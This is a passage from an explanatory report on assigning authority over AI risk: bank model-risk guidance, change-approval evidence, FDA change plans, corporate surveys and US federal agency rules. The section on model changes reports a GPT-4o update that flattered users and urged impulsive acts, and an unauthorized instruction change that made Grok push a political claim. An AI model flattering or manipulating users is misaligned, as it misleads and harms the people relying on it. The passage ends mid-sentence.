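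The regulators also explained why a bank can't rely on a model's users to find its faults. Users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and they tend to focus on whatever affects their own pay or measured performance. At the insurer, household claims managers would probably notice quickly if the assistant started overpaying customers, but if it underpaid them, the division's costs would fall and managers might conclude that the assistant was working well.

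The bank approach depends less on one person's judgment than the government approach does. In government, an authorizing official hears from assessors and then decides, while a bank's control staff could restrict a model that its owner wanted to use. But the bank approach makes responsibility less clear. If the control staff examine a model and don't restrict it, the owner may treat that as approval and blame them when the model fails.

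### What replaced SR 11-7

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, also called SR 26-2. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. But it omits the earlier statements that business units generally own model risk and that control staff should have the authority to restrict models. The agencies now ask more generally for clear roles, defined accountability and attention to conflicts of interest.

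They also state that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how a bank organizes its risk function. This is a sensible warning against relying on organization charts. But the bank study found that the organization of the risk function, including the risk officer's rank and pay, was associated with how much risk a company took. The two don't directly conflict, because the study measured the risk of whole companies and not the quality of model reviews. Still, a reviewer's rank may affect whether anyone acts on a rigorous review.

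SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions. It covers other AI models that fit its definition, so it applies to a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not to a chatbot built on a language model. The agencies say that banks should still use their own risk management practices to choose controls for systems outside the guidance. The OCC said in its accompanying notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that these systems were left out because they are new and developing rapidly, and that it plans to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

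The guidance is not binding. Examiners won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Regulators had nevertheless begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. On November 4, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) bulletin introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, which the OCC now calls "super intelligence" following an executive order. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

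The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may name accountable executives and an owner for each use, and require approval at important points in a system's life. The framework offers these as suggestions for examiners to consider and creates no new requirements for banks. US banking regulators have therefore addressed generative AI since SR 11-7 ended, but they leave each bank to decide who accepts the risk.

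### When outsiders bear the loss

Besides the conflict between a manager and the organization, there can be a conflict between the organization and outsiders who bear some of the losses from its decisions. For example, deposit insurance and the expectation of a government rescue give a bank's lenders less reason to restrain it, so taxpayers may pay for risks that its shareholders profit from.

Giving managers the same interests as the owners doesn't solve this, and might make it worse. Ellul and Yerramilli cite research by Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found that banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did worse in the crisis. This could have been bad luck, since a reasonable risk can still turn out badly, but it doesn't support the idea that aligning managers with owners is enough to make a bank safe.

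In the earlier calculation with 90 sound proposals and 10 harmful ones, requiring both approvals became the best rule once approving a harmful proposal did more than about 5.1 times as much harm as approving a sound one did good. Suppose approving a sound proposal does 1 unit of good, and approving a harmful one does 3 units of harm to the organization but 30 to society as a whole, including the organization's 3.

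| Rule | Net value to the organization | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer is enough | 78.3 | −18.9 |
| One reviewer | 75.0 | 21.0 |
| Both must approve | 71.7 | 60.9 |

The organization prefers the most lenient rule, even though society would be best served by the strictest. Under the lenient rule, the organization gains 6.6 units relative to the strict one, while society loses 79.8. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest, because the reviewers are equally accurate under every rule and the organization is correctly pursuing its own interest.

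Moving risk acceptance from a division to headquarters wouldn't help here. A central risk officer might correct a division head who ignores losses to the rest of the company, but an officer whose job is to protect the company will still count a harmful approval as 3, not 30. Risk officers' standing seems to have helped banks control their own risks, but standing alone doesn't give anyone a reason to count risks to other people.

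A policy that makes organizations count every outside harm but no outside benefits would make them too cautious. If each sound approval were worth 6 units to society instead of 1, society would also do slightly better under the lenient rule. An AI system that finds diseases early could be such a case, since patients would gain much more than the hospital would.

### Making outside losses count

One remedy is to make the organization pay for the harm, through compensation or fines. In the example, outsiders bear 27 of the 30 units. The organization would switch to requiring both approvals if it expected to pay just over 2 of those 27 units. The expected payment would be 2.7 units if one victim in ten recovered their full losses, which is enough, but only 1.35 if one in twenty did.

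Partial liability can therefore change an approval rule, but it works only if victims can tell that an AI system harmed them. The insurer's underpaid customers may never learn that a clause entitled them to more. Liability also does little to deter an organization that would go bankrupt before it could pay.

Another remedy is to change whose interests decision-makers must consider. Macey and O'Hara, cited by Ellul and Yerramilli, argue that bank directors and officers should owe duties to creditors as well as shareholders. The older federal rule that Tenable reproduces goes much further, since the authorizing official explicitly accepts risk to individuals, other organizations and the nation. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which could lead a bank to think mostly about its own losses. SR 11-7 used the broader phrase "adverse consequences", although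 its examples were mostly about harm to the bank.

Listing outsiders in a definition forces someone to write down what might happen to them, but it doesn't give the official a personal reason to care. "Acceptance" is also a slightly misleading word for this kind of decision. The insurer can accept a risk to its own money, but when it accepts that 12 customers will receive too little, it imposes a loss on people who haven't agreed to it.

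An organization could instead let the head of the household division accept losses that fall on the division, while the executive committee sets a limit on errors that hurt customers, which only the committee could raise. This would prevent a division from weighing customers' losses against its own savings case by case. The committee also benefits from those savings, however, so the limit would be more credible if a regulator or an outside auditor could check it. Where a mistake could cause very serious harm to the public, there is a good argument for giving an outside body part of the decision right, because nobody inside the organization has a strong enough reason to refuse the risk.

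### The objection to distant risk officers

A more independent approver usually knows less about the system. Jensen and Meckling's argument about specific knowledge applies strongly to risk, because the important facts are often small and local. A risk officer may see that the assistant makes 60 errors in 2,000 claims without realizing that most involve elderly customers who rarely complain. The bank regulators' competence requirement only partly solves this problem, because an officer who reviews claims tools, hiring tools and pricing models can't be an expert in all of them.

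Risk officers may also have too little reason to approve anything, because people will blame them for a system that fails but seldom thank them for one that works. Suppose an officer takes the full blame for a harmful approval but gets only a tenth of the credit for a sound one. If a harmful approval does three times as much harm to the organization as a sound one does good, the officer will act as if the harm were 30 times the benefit, and will want the strict rule.

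In the example, this happens to match society's interests exactly. But the officer would be just as strict about a tool for summarizing meeting notes, where a failure hurts nobody outside the organization. Excessive caution is therefore a poor substitute for counting outside losses, because it doesn't vary with their size.

The bank study offers some evidence that strong risk functions aren't always too cautious. Companies with a higher index had better returns relative to the risk of their shares, and in Ellul and Yerramilli's earlier draft their returns were also higher before adjusting for risk. Investors should have done worse if powerful risk officers had mainly blocked profitable business. But returns don't capture what customers lost if banks refused sound loans, and the study covers banks in a period that ended in a financial crisis, when caution was unusually likely to pay off.

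An organization can reduce these problems without giving the decision back to whoever proposed the system. The insurer could send only the more consequential uses to the risk officer, require written reasons for a refusal, and let the division appeal to the executive committee. It could review a sample of refusals each year along with the failures, since reviewing failures alone would not show when it had been wrong to refuse a system.

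## Who should approve changes to a model already in use?

The head of the insurer's household division accepted that 12 customers in every 2,000 would receive too little, but that decision covered only one version of the claims assistant. The supplier's next version, or the same version with reworded instructions, may make different mistakes. Somebody has to approve each of these changes, and there could be dozens a year.

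For decades, software teams have had to decide who approves changes to software already in use. Some use peer review, in which another member of the team checks a change before release. Others send changes to a change advisory board, a committee outside the team. Large surveys suggest that outside approval slows teams down without preventing failures. The evidence for the delay is fairly good, but the evidence on failures is weaker, and neither finding applies straightforwardly to AI models.

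### Slower releases, and about as many failures

The best-known evidence comes from the State of DevOps surveys, now run by DORA, a research program at Google Cloud. (DevOps means combining the work of building software with the work of running it.) Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018), in *Accelerate*, draw on the surveys from 2014 to 2017, which collected over 23,000 responses from more than 2,000 organizations. The surveys measure a team's performance in four ways:

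- deployment frequency, which is how often the team releases changes
- lead time, which is how long finished code takes to reach users
- time to restore, which is how long the team takes to recover from an incident
- change failure rate, which is the share of releases that degrade the service and then need a repair

*Management Practices for Software*, a reader's notes on *Accelerate*, lists the four arrangements that Forsgren and colleagues compared: outside approval of every change, outside approval of only high-risk changes, peer review, and no approval at all. Teams that needed outside approval for every change released less often, took longer over each release and recovered more slowly, but their change failure rate was no different. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant relationship with performance. Forsgren and colleagues conclude that outside approval is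 "worse than having no change approval process at all," the first quotation listed on Goodreads' *Accelerate Quotes*.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) studied the question again, with almost 1,000 new respondents. Those whose organizations required a board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, whatever the process.

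Only 12% of respondents were low performers, so most teams with outside approval would still perform reasonably well despite the figure of 2.6. If half of all respondents worked under outside approval, for example, about 17% of them would be low performers, compared with 7% of the rest.

The 2019 survey found worse performance where outsiders approved significant changes, but the earlier surveys found no such relationship when only high-risk changes needed approval. *Accelerate* also lists having a change approval board among the factors that did not predict performance. A board that reviews every typo correction is probably much worse than one that reviews ten risky changes a year, and the surveys provide little evidence about the second kind.

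Peer review is also a form of approval. Forrester's *The New Change Management* points out that the research compares centralized with decentralized approval and does not test whether an organization needs a change process. Requiring a colleague to approve a change before release satisfies Fama and Jensen's rule that people should not approve their own proposals.

### Could boards prevent failures without the surveys showing it?

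The respondents estimated their own teams' speed and failure rates. DORA recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to invite others, so the sample leans toward people who already knew about DevOps and may have disliked boards. The 2019 report gives a margin of error of 3%, but the usual formula assumes a random sample. Martin Fowler, a software engineer who wrote a foreword to *Accelerate*, praises the work but wants other teams to confirm it by other methods. He also admits the results support advice he was already giving.

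Dislike of boards doesn't fully explain the pattern. An annoyed engineer would probably blame the board for failures as well as delays, yet the earlier surveys linked boards only to delays and slow recovery. However, people probably know how long they wait for approval better than they know what share of releases fail. If their estimates of the failure rate are poor, the surveys could miss a real benefit of board approval.

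Reverse causation is a bigger problem, as it was in the studies of centralization. DORA observes in its guide to change approval that organizations often add heavier approval after stability problems. Suppose changes to stable systems fail 10% of the time, changes to unstable systems fail 15% of the time, and a board prevents a third of failures. If companies put boards only over the unstable systems, changes to both kinds of system will fail 10% of the time. A survey would then show no difference between systems with and without boards, even though the boards prevent failures.

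This is less of a worry for the finding on speed, since waiting for a committee takes time whatever led the company to set it up. DORA also found that teams with more approvals tended to make larger, less frequent releases, which failed more often. A board could plausibly cause the failures it is supposed to prevent in this way. But the surveys compare different teams at one point in time, so they can't show what would happen if a particular team abolished its board.

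Two of the results are also probably misworded. *Accelerate* says outside approval is negatively correlated with lead time, which would literally mean that releases are faster with it. The 2019 report has a sentence that would literally mean heavy approval goes with fewer failures, just before it reports no evidence of that. Both support the complaint in *A review of Accelerate*, by a practicing engineer, that the book uses statistical language sloppily, though the engineer thinks most of its recommendations are fine.

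### Boards that approved almost everything

For its 2021 review, *Implementing Technology Change*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used companies' opinions and their records of over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Only 1.6% of changes caused an incident, but 3.8% of those the firms classed as major did, according to Out-Law News' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*. Failed changes caused 7.4% of incidents that affected customers and 24% of high-severity incidents, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021).

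Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none in 2019. In a passage quoted in Johnston's *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (2021), the FCA wrote that this raised questions about how much assurance boards provide. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) describes the pattern as rubber-stamping. The FCA also suggested that boards may work more like flight control, which would mean scheduling changes and preventing conflicts between them.

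The figures could have an explanation more favorable to review boards. Teams that expect a review may fix a change's faults or drop it beforehand, so the board sees mostly sound proposals. An approval rate can't show whether this happens, or what share of bad changes the board stops. Suppose a board approves 92 of 100 major changes, and 3.8% of those, or about 3.5, cause incidents. The board stopped about 70% of the bad changes if all 8 it rejected would have caused incidents, but only about 8% if it picked the 8 at random.

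Boards that rejected no changes are harder to defend. The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change* gives an average of 35,000 changes per firm, which implies a sample of about 25 firms and about 100 incidents per firm from major changes. If an average firm's board reviewed all its major changes and rejected none, it approved about 100 that caused incidents. The board may have asked for improvements to other changes before approving them, and teams may have been more careful because they expected a review. But teams have less reason to be careful once they notice that the board never rejects anything.

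Rubber-stamping therefore seems the better explanation for these boards, although the 90% figure is compatible with either. A firm could find out by recording how many proposals teams amend or withdraw because of the board. It could also occasionally submit a change with a known fault, which it doesn't intend to release, and see whether anyone on the board objects.

Emergency changes caused incidents 1.5% of the time, slightly less often than changes in general, although they often get less scrutiny. The FCA thought people may be more alert to risk in an emergency, so the lower rate may not mean that scrutiny adds little. The review also found that firms with smaller and more frequent releases had higher success rates. This agrees with DORA's results, which come from a different kind of data. However, firms with modern, reliable systems may simply find frequent releases easier.

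### Why changes to a model are harder to check

DORA counts a change as failed when it degrades the service and the team has to repair it. A team usually notices an outage quickly. But if a new version of the claims assistant underpays 30 customers in 2,000, up from 12, the assistant keeps running and the release counts as a success. The finding that outside approval doesn't reduce failures therefore applies mostly to failures that people notice.

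Changes to a model are also harder for a colleague to review than changes to ordinary code. A colleague can read changed code and often work out what depends on it, but can't do this with the millions or billions of numbers in a model's weights. Reworded instructions are easy to read, but their effects are hard to predict. If the engineer tells the assistant to flag suspected fraud more readily, its summaries might also start to leave out facts that favor the customer. The reviewer has to rely mostly on test results, which cover only some of what the assistant does.

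If a new version makes a serious error in one claim in 5,000, a test on 2,000 randomly chosen claims has a 67% chance of containing no such claim. If the insurer handles 100,000 household claims a year, about 20 customers a year would experience the error. Testing more claims makes it easier to find rare errors of a known kind, but testers who check only payments won't notice if the new version has started writing rude letters.

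### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, after its usual review. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, but its release process did not include a test for it.

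OpenAI decided to go ahead because of the positive signals from users. Its account does not identify who made this decision. The expert testers could only give input. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its measures of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If that assessment was right, an approver who checked each change separately could have approved them all and still released a sycophantic model.

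A board might not have helped either, because members who looked at the same favorable tests would have had the same reasons to approve. The expert testers could have stopped the release if they had been given the right to block it. Such a rule could also delay harmless updates that make testers uneasy, but OpenAI does not report how often that happens.

Afterward, OpenAI committed to explicitly approving model behavior at each launch and to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. These changes give testers' doubts more weight, but they leave open who decides when testers' judgment conflicts with the measurements.

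OpenAI was better at reversing the update than at stopping it. The rollout began on a Thursday. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to make changes like these without waiting for a committee. But even a quick reversal can't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed, so it is a poor substitute for approval before release when a model gives health advice.

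### A change that skipped review

On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the instructions for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on the social network X. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said the change was unauthorized and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. One user had only asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Grok stopped within a few hours.

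xAI had a review process for changes to these instructions, but somebody circumvented it. The reviewers held formal authority over the instructions, while real authority belonged to anyone who had enough access to edit them. No reviewer weighed any evidence about the change, and editing instructions takes minutes, since it requires no training run. xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone answered for it.

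The company then published Grok's instructions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and invited the public to comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Outsiders can spot a strange instruction more easily when the instructions are public, but they have to trust that the published version is the one in use, and the instructions don't show changes to the model's weights.

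The change never reached a reviewer, so a stricter board would have made no difference. The insurer could instead configure its release system to block any change without a recorded approval from a second person. DORA recommends something similar for ordinary code, with each approval logged alongside the change and its author. Some administrator will still be able to override the system, so the insurer should have each override automatically alert someone else.

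OpenAI needed better evidence and a clearer rule for acting on doubts, while xAI needed to enforce a rule it already had. Both accounts come from companies that had reason to present themselves well. Both failures were also unusually conspicuous, and a less noticeable one, such as a model treating some customers worse, may never prompt a public explanation.

### When the supplier makes the change

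OpenAI didn't proactively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the update to be subtle. Organizations whose employees were using ChatGPT that week got a different model, and no one at those organizations had approved the change.

Untracked supplier changes were a problem before language models. Suppliers did about 30% of the development work for the firms in the FCA's sample, yet most of the firms did not track suppliers' changes. Suppliers caused 18% of the IT failures that firms reported to the FCA in 2019, and their changes caused 22% of those, or about 4% of all reported failures. The true share could be higher, because a firm that doesn't know about a change can't easily identify it as the cause.

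Contracts can require suppliers to notify customers of changes, as Morgan Lewis' *FCA Publishes Report on Implementing Technology Change* (2021) recommends. Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021) suggest agreeing on different procedures for minor and major changes. The insurer could also ask its supplier to keep the old version available while the insurer tests the new one. This usually only delays the change, since suppliers eventually retire old versions. The technology manager then has to choose between the new version, another supplier and no assistant. The last option is realistic only if the adjusters can still handle claims without one.

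Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that suppliers should control the release of dangerous capabilities, while the organization using a model should have the final say over consequential actions. The organization knows its own rules and customers and answers for the results. Wang bases this on a comparison of policy documents, not on outcomes, and is promoting a particular system for recording and approving AI actions. The division of authority still makes sense. An insurer, for example, can't inspect the supplier's training but can decide whether a model's draft leads to a payment.

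Controlling a model's actions only partly protects against a worse model. In the insurer's original test, the adjusters caught 80% of the assistant's errors. If a new version made 150 errors in 2,000 claims and they caught the same share, 30 customers would be underpaid, even though an adjuster had decided every claim. The insurer could detect an unannounced change by running a fixed set of claims through the assistant every night. It should compare error rates instead of exact wording, since a language model may word the same answer differently each time.

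### Approving a class of changes in advance

AI tools also give approvers more changes to ordinary software to review. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI increases the amount of software teams release but often reduces stability. A board that was already approving almost everything is unlikely to examine twice as many changes carefully.

An organization can reduce this workload by approving a class of changes once. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for managing IT, has long allowed "standard changes" that need no further approval, as Continuous Delivery (2010) explains. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more demanding version for medical devices that contain AI.

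A company that significantly changes an authorized device normally has to submit it to the FDA again. Since 2022, US law has allowed the company to include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the company can later make the changes it describes without a new application. The FDA's guidance, which it finalized in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

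- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results that a new version must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the company will control the risks

For example, a company whose software looks for tumors on scans might plan to retrain it on images from newer scanners. The plan would specify which images the company may use and what share of tumors the new version must find. If a new version misses that target, the company can't release it under the plan. The plan also wouldn't cover a new medical use for the software.

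The FDA makes its decision before the company has a finished product ready to release, so it can spend time on the tests and limits. Like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, it relies on verifiable proof instead of judging each version itself, so a lot depends on the quality of the tests.

| | Peer review | Board review | Approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges each change | A colleague on the team | A committee outside the team | The team, using limits that someone else approved |
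| Main cause of delay | The colleague's workload | Waiting for the committee | Writing the plan, then running the tests |
| What it is likely to miss | Problems the whole team overlooks | Details that outsiders don't understand | Problems that the planned tests don't cover |

A plan for the insurer's assistant could cover the supplier's minor updates and changes to the wording of the drafting instructions. It would exclude new tools, such as access to the payment system. The head of the household division would approve the plan, because the plan's error limit determines how many customers may be underpaid. Testers who don't report to the engineer would run the tests, and the technology manager would release any version that passed.

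Chance makes the limit hard to set. Suppose the testers use 2,000 new claims each time and reject any version that underpays more than 12 customers. A version as good as the old one would fail about 42% of the time, while one that makes 50% more errors would pass about 9% of the time. With 20,000 claims and a limit of 140, the equally good version would fail only about 3% of the time, and the worse one would almost never pass. Reusing the same claims makes comparisons steadier, but the team may gradually adjust its instructions to suit those claims.

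Approval in advance wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update if the plan had contained the same tests that OpenAI used. A plan therefore needs a way to handle problems that its tests don't catch. The insurer could let any tester or adjuster remove a change from the plan by giving a written reason. The head of the division would then have to decide on that change individually. If this happened to nearly every change, the plan would save no time, but the insurer would learn that its tests were missing something.

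Small increases in errors can also add up. If the plan allows each version to make 5% more errors than the one before, ten successive updates could raise the error rate by 63% without breaking the rule. The testers should compare every new version with the one whose risk the head of the division originally accepted.

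## How do companies and government agencies assign authority over AI now?

The insurer has named one person for each decision about its claims assistant. Real companies seldom publish that much detail, so the evidence about them comes mostly from surveys, usually about who controls the money or who takes the blame. US federal agencies have to publish far more, and their records suggest that a lot depends on an earlier decision about whether a system counts as risky enough to need special safeguards.

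### Who has the last word in large companies

No academic or official survey appears to cover who approves AI uses in large companies. The closest figures come from ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern IT, and from three commercial firms that sell research, advice or technology. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026) summarizes the analyst firm's survey. IBM's *Chief AI Officers cut through complexity to create new paths to value* covers chief AI officers (CAIOs), the executives in charge of an organization's AI strategy. Deloitte surveyed technology leaders between December 2025 and February 2026.

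| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdantix | 306 senior leaders responsible for corporate AI strategy | Who makes the final decision on major AI investments | Chief executive 40%, CIO or head of IT 23%, CAIO 4% |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals in audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology | Who is ultimately responsible for AI | Board or executives 28%, CIO or chief technology officer 18%, chief information security officer 13%, don't know 20% |
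| IBM | More than 600 CAIOs, in early 2025 | Whether the CAIO controls the AI budget | 61% do |
| Deloitte | 662 senior technology leaders at organizations with revenue of at least $1 billion | Who holds decision rights | Business units, technology leaders and councils, with no percentages |

The published accounts paraphrase the questions and name no outside sponsor, although IBM worked with the Dubai Future Foundation and the research firm Oxford Economics.

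Chief executives most often make the final decision on big investments, but the 40% figure probably overstates their role in approving uses. A chief executive who signs off on a €20 million AI platform is unlikely to review each use employees later find for it. According to Verdantix, committees, finance chiefs and chief technology officers mostly influence the investment decision rather than make it. None of these accounts gives a percentage for business units.

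About 48% of Verdantix's respondents had a chief AI officer (CAIO), but only about one in twelve of those organizations lets the CAIO make the final decision on major investments. This seems to conflict with IBM's finding that 61% of CAIOs control the AI budget. CAIOs may control spending within a budget while the chief executive decides on anything large. The results may also differ because IBM asked CAIOs about their own power, while Verdantix asked a wider group of leaders.

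It is also unclear how many companies have a CAIO. IBM contacted more than 2,300 organizations in 2025 and found that 26% had one. A year later the figure was 76%, according to IBM's *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer* (2026). Some of this growth is probably real, but the later figure comes from a survey of 2,000 chief executives (PropertyCasualty360, 2026), and the two samples may differ in other ways. The mix of industries matters a lot, since 83% of the financial companies in Verdantix's survey had a CAIO.

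The ISACA figures measure responsibility rather than the right to decide. The respondents are mostly specialists, and some of them may not know what their board has agreed. But specialists are the people who would have to act in an emergency, and 56% of them didn't know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident.

Participants in a roundtable held by the law firm Loeb & Loeb said that some companies use one central AI governance team, while others use a "federated" structure in which business units keep responsibility and appoint their own AI leads, so authority is divided rather than held jointly. Under both structures, participants complained most about slow approval. They also said that few organizations have mature processes for handling new versions of a model after launch. The firm doesn't say how many companies took part or used each structure.

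### Does central authority bring higher returns?

According to IBM's *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025), chief AI officers who run centralized or hub-and-spoke arrangements see a 36% higher return on AI investment than those who run decentralized ones. This is a relative difference, so if the decentralized group's return were 10%, the other group's would be 13.6%. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that organizations with centralized or hub-and-spoke arrangements also move twice as many pilots into production.

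In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, a central team usually sets standards and supplies tools, while the units choose and run their own projects. That would be divided authority, but it becomes joint if the hub must also agree to each project. IBM's figure combines both kinds of hub-and-spoke organization with fully centralized ones, so the insurer couldn't use it to choose between centralizing everything and leaving some decisions to its divisions.

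IBM's summary doesn't explain how the returns were measured. If the figures are the CAIOs' own estimates, they may favor central control even if no one exaggerates. A CAIO who runs every project can see what each one gained, but one in a decentralized company may never hear about savings in a distant unit.

Successful companies may also centralize because their projects are already working. SiliconANGLE describes early AI projects as mostly decentralized, with more advanced organizations moving toward a central hub. Suppose experienced companies earn 18% on their AI investments and beginners earn 10%, whether or not they centralize. If three-quarters of centralized companies are experienced but only a quarter of decentralized ones are, the centralized companies will average 16% and the decentralized ones 12%. Centralized companies would then earn a third more, close to IBM's figure, even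 though centralization had no effect.

IBM's other figures have similar problems. Organizations with a CAIO had a 10% higher return in the 2025 research and a 5% higher return in the 2026 research. But the 2025 survey covered only CAIOs, and the summary doesn't give the source of the figures for organizations without one. IBM's *The multiplier effect* also attributes a 36% gain to centralized and hub-and-spoke models, but it refers to chief *data* officers and "performance" rather than CAIOs and returns. The matching figure could be a coincidence or a loose restatement of the same result. IBM also has an interest in the answer because it sells AI systems and advice on managing them.

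Verdantix instead argues that CIOs are often better placed than chief executives to judge AI investments, because they already control the IT architecture and budget. That is plausible, but its summary doesn't compare results at companies where CIOs decide with results at companies where chief executives do. These surveys are weaker evidence than Weill's work on IT, which at least compared some of its patterns with companies' financial results. They give companies very little reason to centralize AI decisions in the hope of higher returns.

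### The rules for US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, sets out who decides what in much more detail. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run. The memorandum covers nearly all executive agencies but excludes AI that is part of a national security system.

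Every agency must have a chief AI officer (CAIO), who can be an existing official such as the CIO. The CAIO advises the head of the agency, keeps an inventory of AI uses, and oversees compliance. Large agencies also need an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs it, and the CAIO is vice-chair. Its members include people responsible for security, budgets, legal advice, privacy and civil rights. The board coordinates and governs the agency's use of AI, but the memorandum doesn't require it to approve each use.

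The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, screening job applicants and deciding who gets benefits.

For high-impact uses, an agency has to test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and collect feedback. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to do all this or stop using the system.

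| Decision | Who makes it | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| A use on the presumed list isn't high-impact after all | An appropriate agency official | Written notice to the CAIO, who can overrule it |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A trained official at the "lowest appropriate level" | Comments from a reviewer who didn't help develop the system |
| A high-impact use can skip a safeguard | The CAIO, who can't delegate the decision | Report to OMB within 30 days, a public summary and yearly renewal |
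| A pilot can run without the full safeguards | The CAIO | Limited scale and duration |

Federal agencies divide authority over AI. They decide whether to accept risks locally, and OMB encourages them to give that decision to whoever is accountable for the results of the work. They decide on waivers centrally. The official who accepts the risk must receive an independent reviewer's comments but doesn't have to follow them.

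Jensen and Meckling's argument probably supports keeping risk acceptance close to the work. Fama and Jensen's might count against the CAIO's job, which combines promoting AI across the agency with policing it. A CAIO whose superiors judge success by how many systems the agency adopts has a reason to grant waivers freely. The rule against delegation limits how many people can grant waivers, but it doesn't remove that incentive.

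OMB also requires a written risk assessment for each waiver. The CAIO must conclude that meeting the requirement would either increase overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to publish the number of waivers, including those for systems they are allowed to keep secret.

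### Few waivers, but many exemptions

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of the growth came from better reporting. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began including research projects. Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to GovExec (2026).

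Agencies decided that another 110 uses weren't high-impact, even though they belonged to categories that agencies must presume to be. In many of these cases, agencies claimed that the AI's output wasn't a "principal basis" for any decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analyzed the inventory, considers this test extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would prefer to ask whether the system plays any part in the decision.

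Friedler's test would be easier to apply but would cover many trivial uses, such as a tool that corrects the spelling in a case file. The current test is flawed because an AI system can settle the outcome for most people while a human formally decides. Suppose a system ranks 500 job applicants and a manager interviews the top 20. The manager chooses whom to hire, but the ranking has already eliminated the other 480.

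In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). Under M-25-21, however, AI used for pre-employment screening is presumed to be high-impact. The two are compatible if the AI plays only a minor role, but an agency in a hurry could easily treat OPM's advice as a general exemption.

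When the April 2026 deadline passed, some agencies changed their classifications. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies did:

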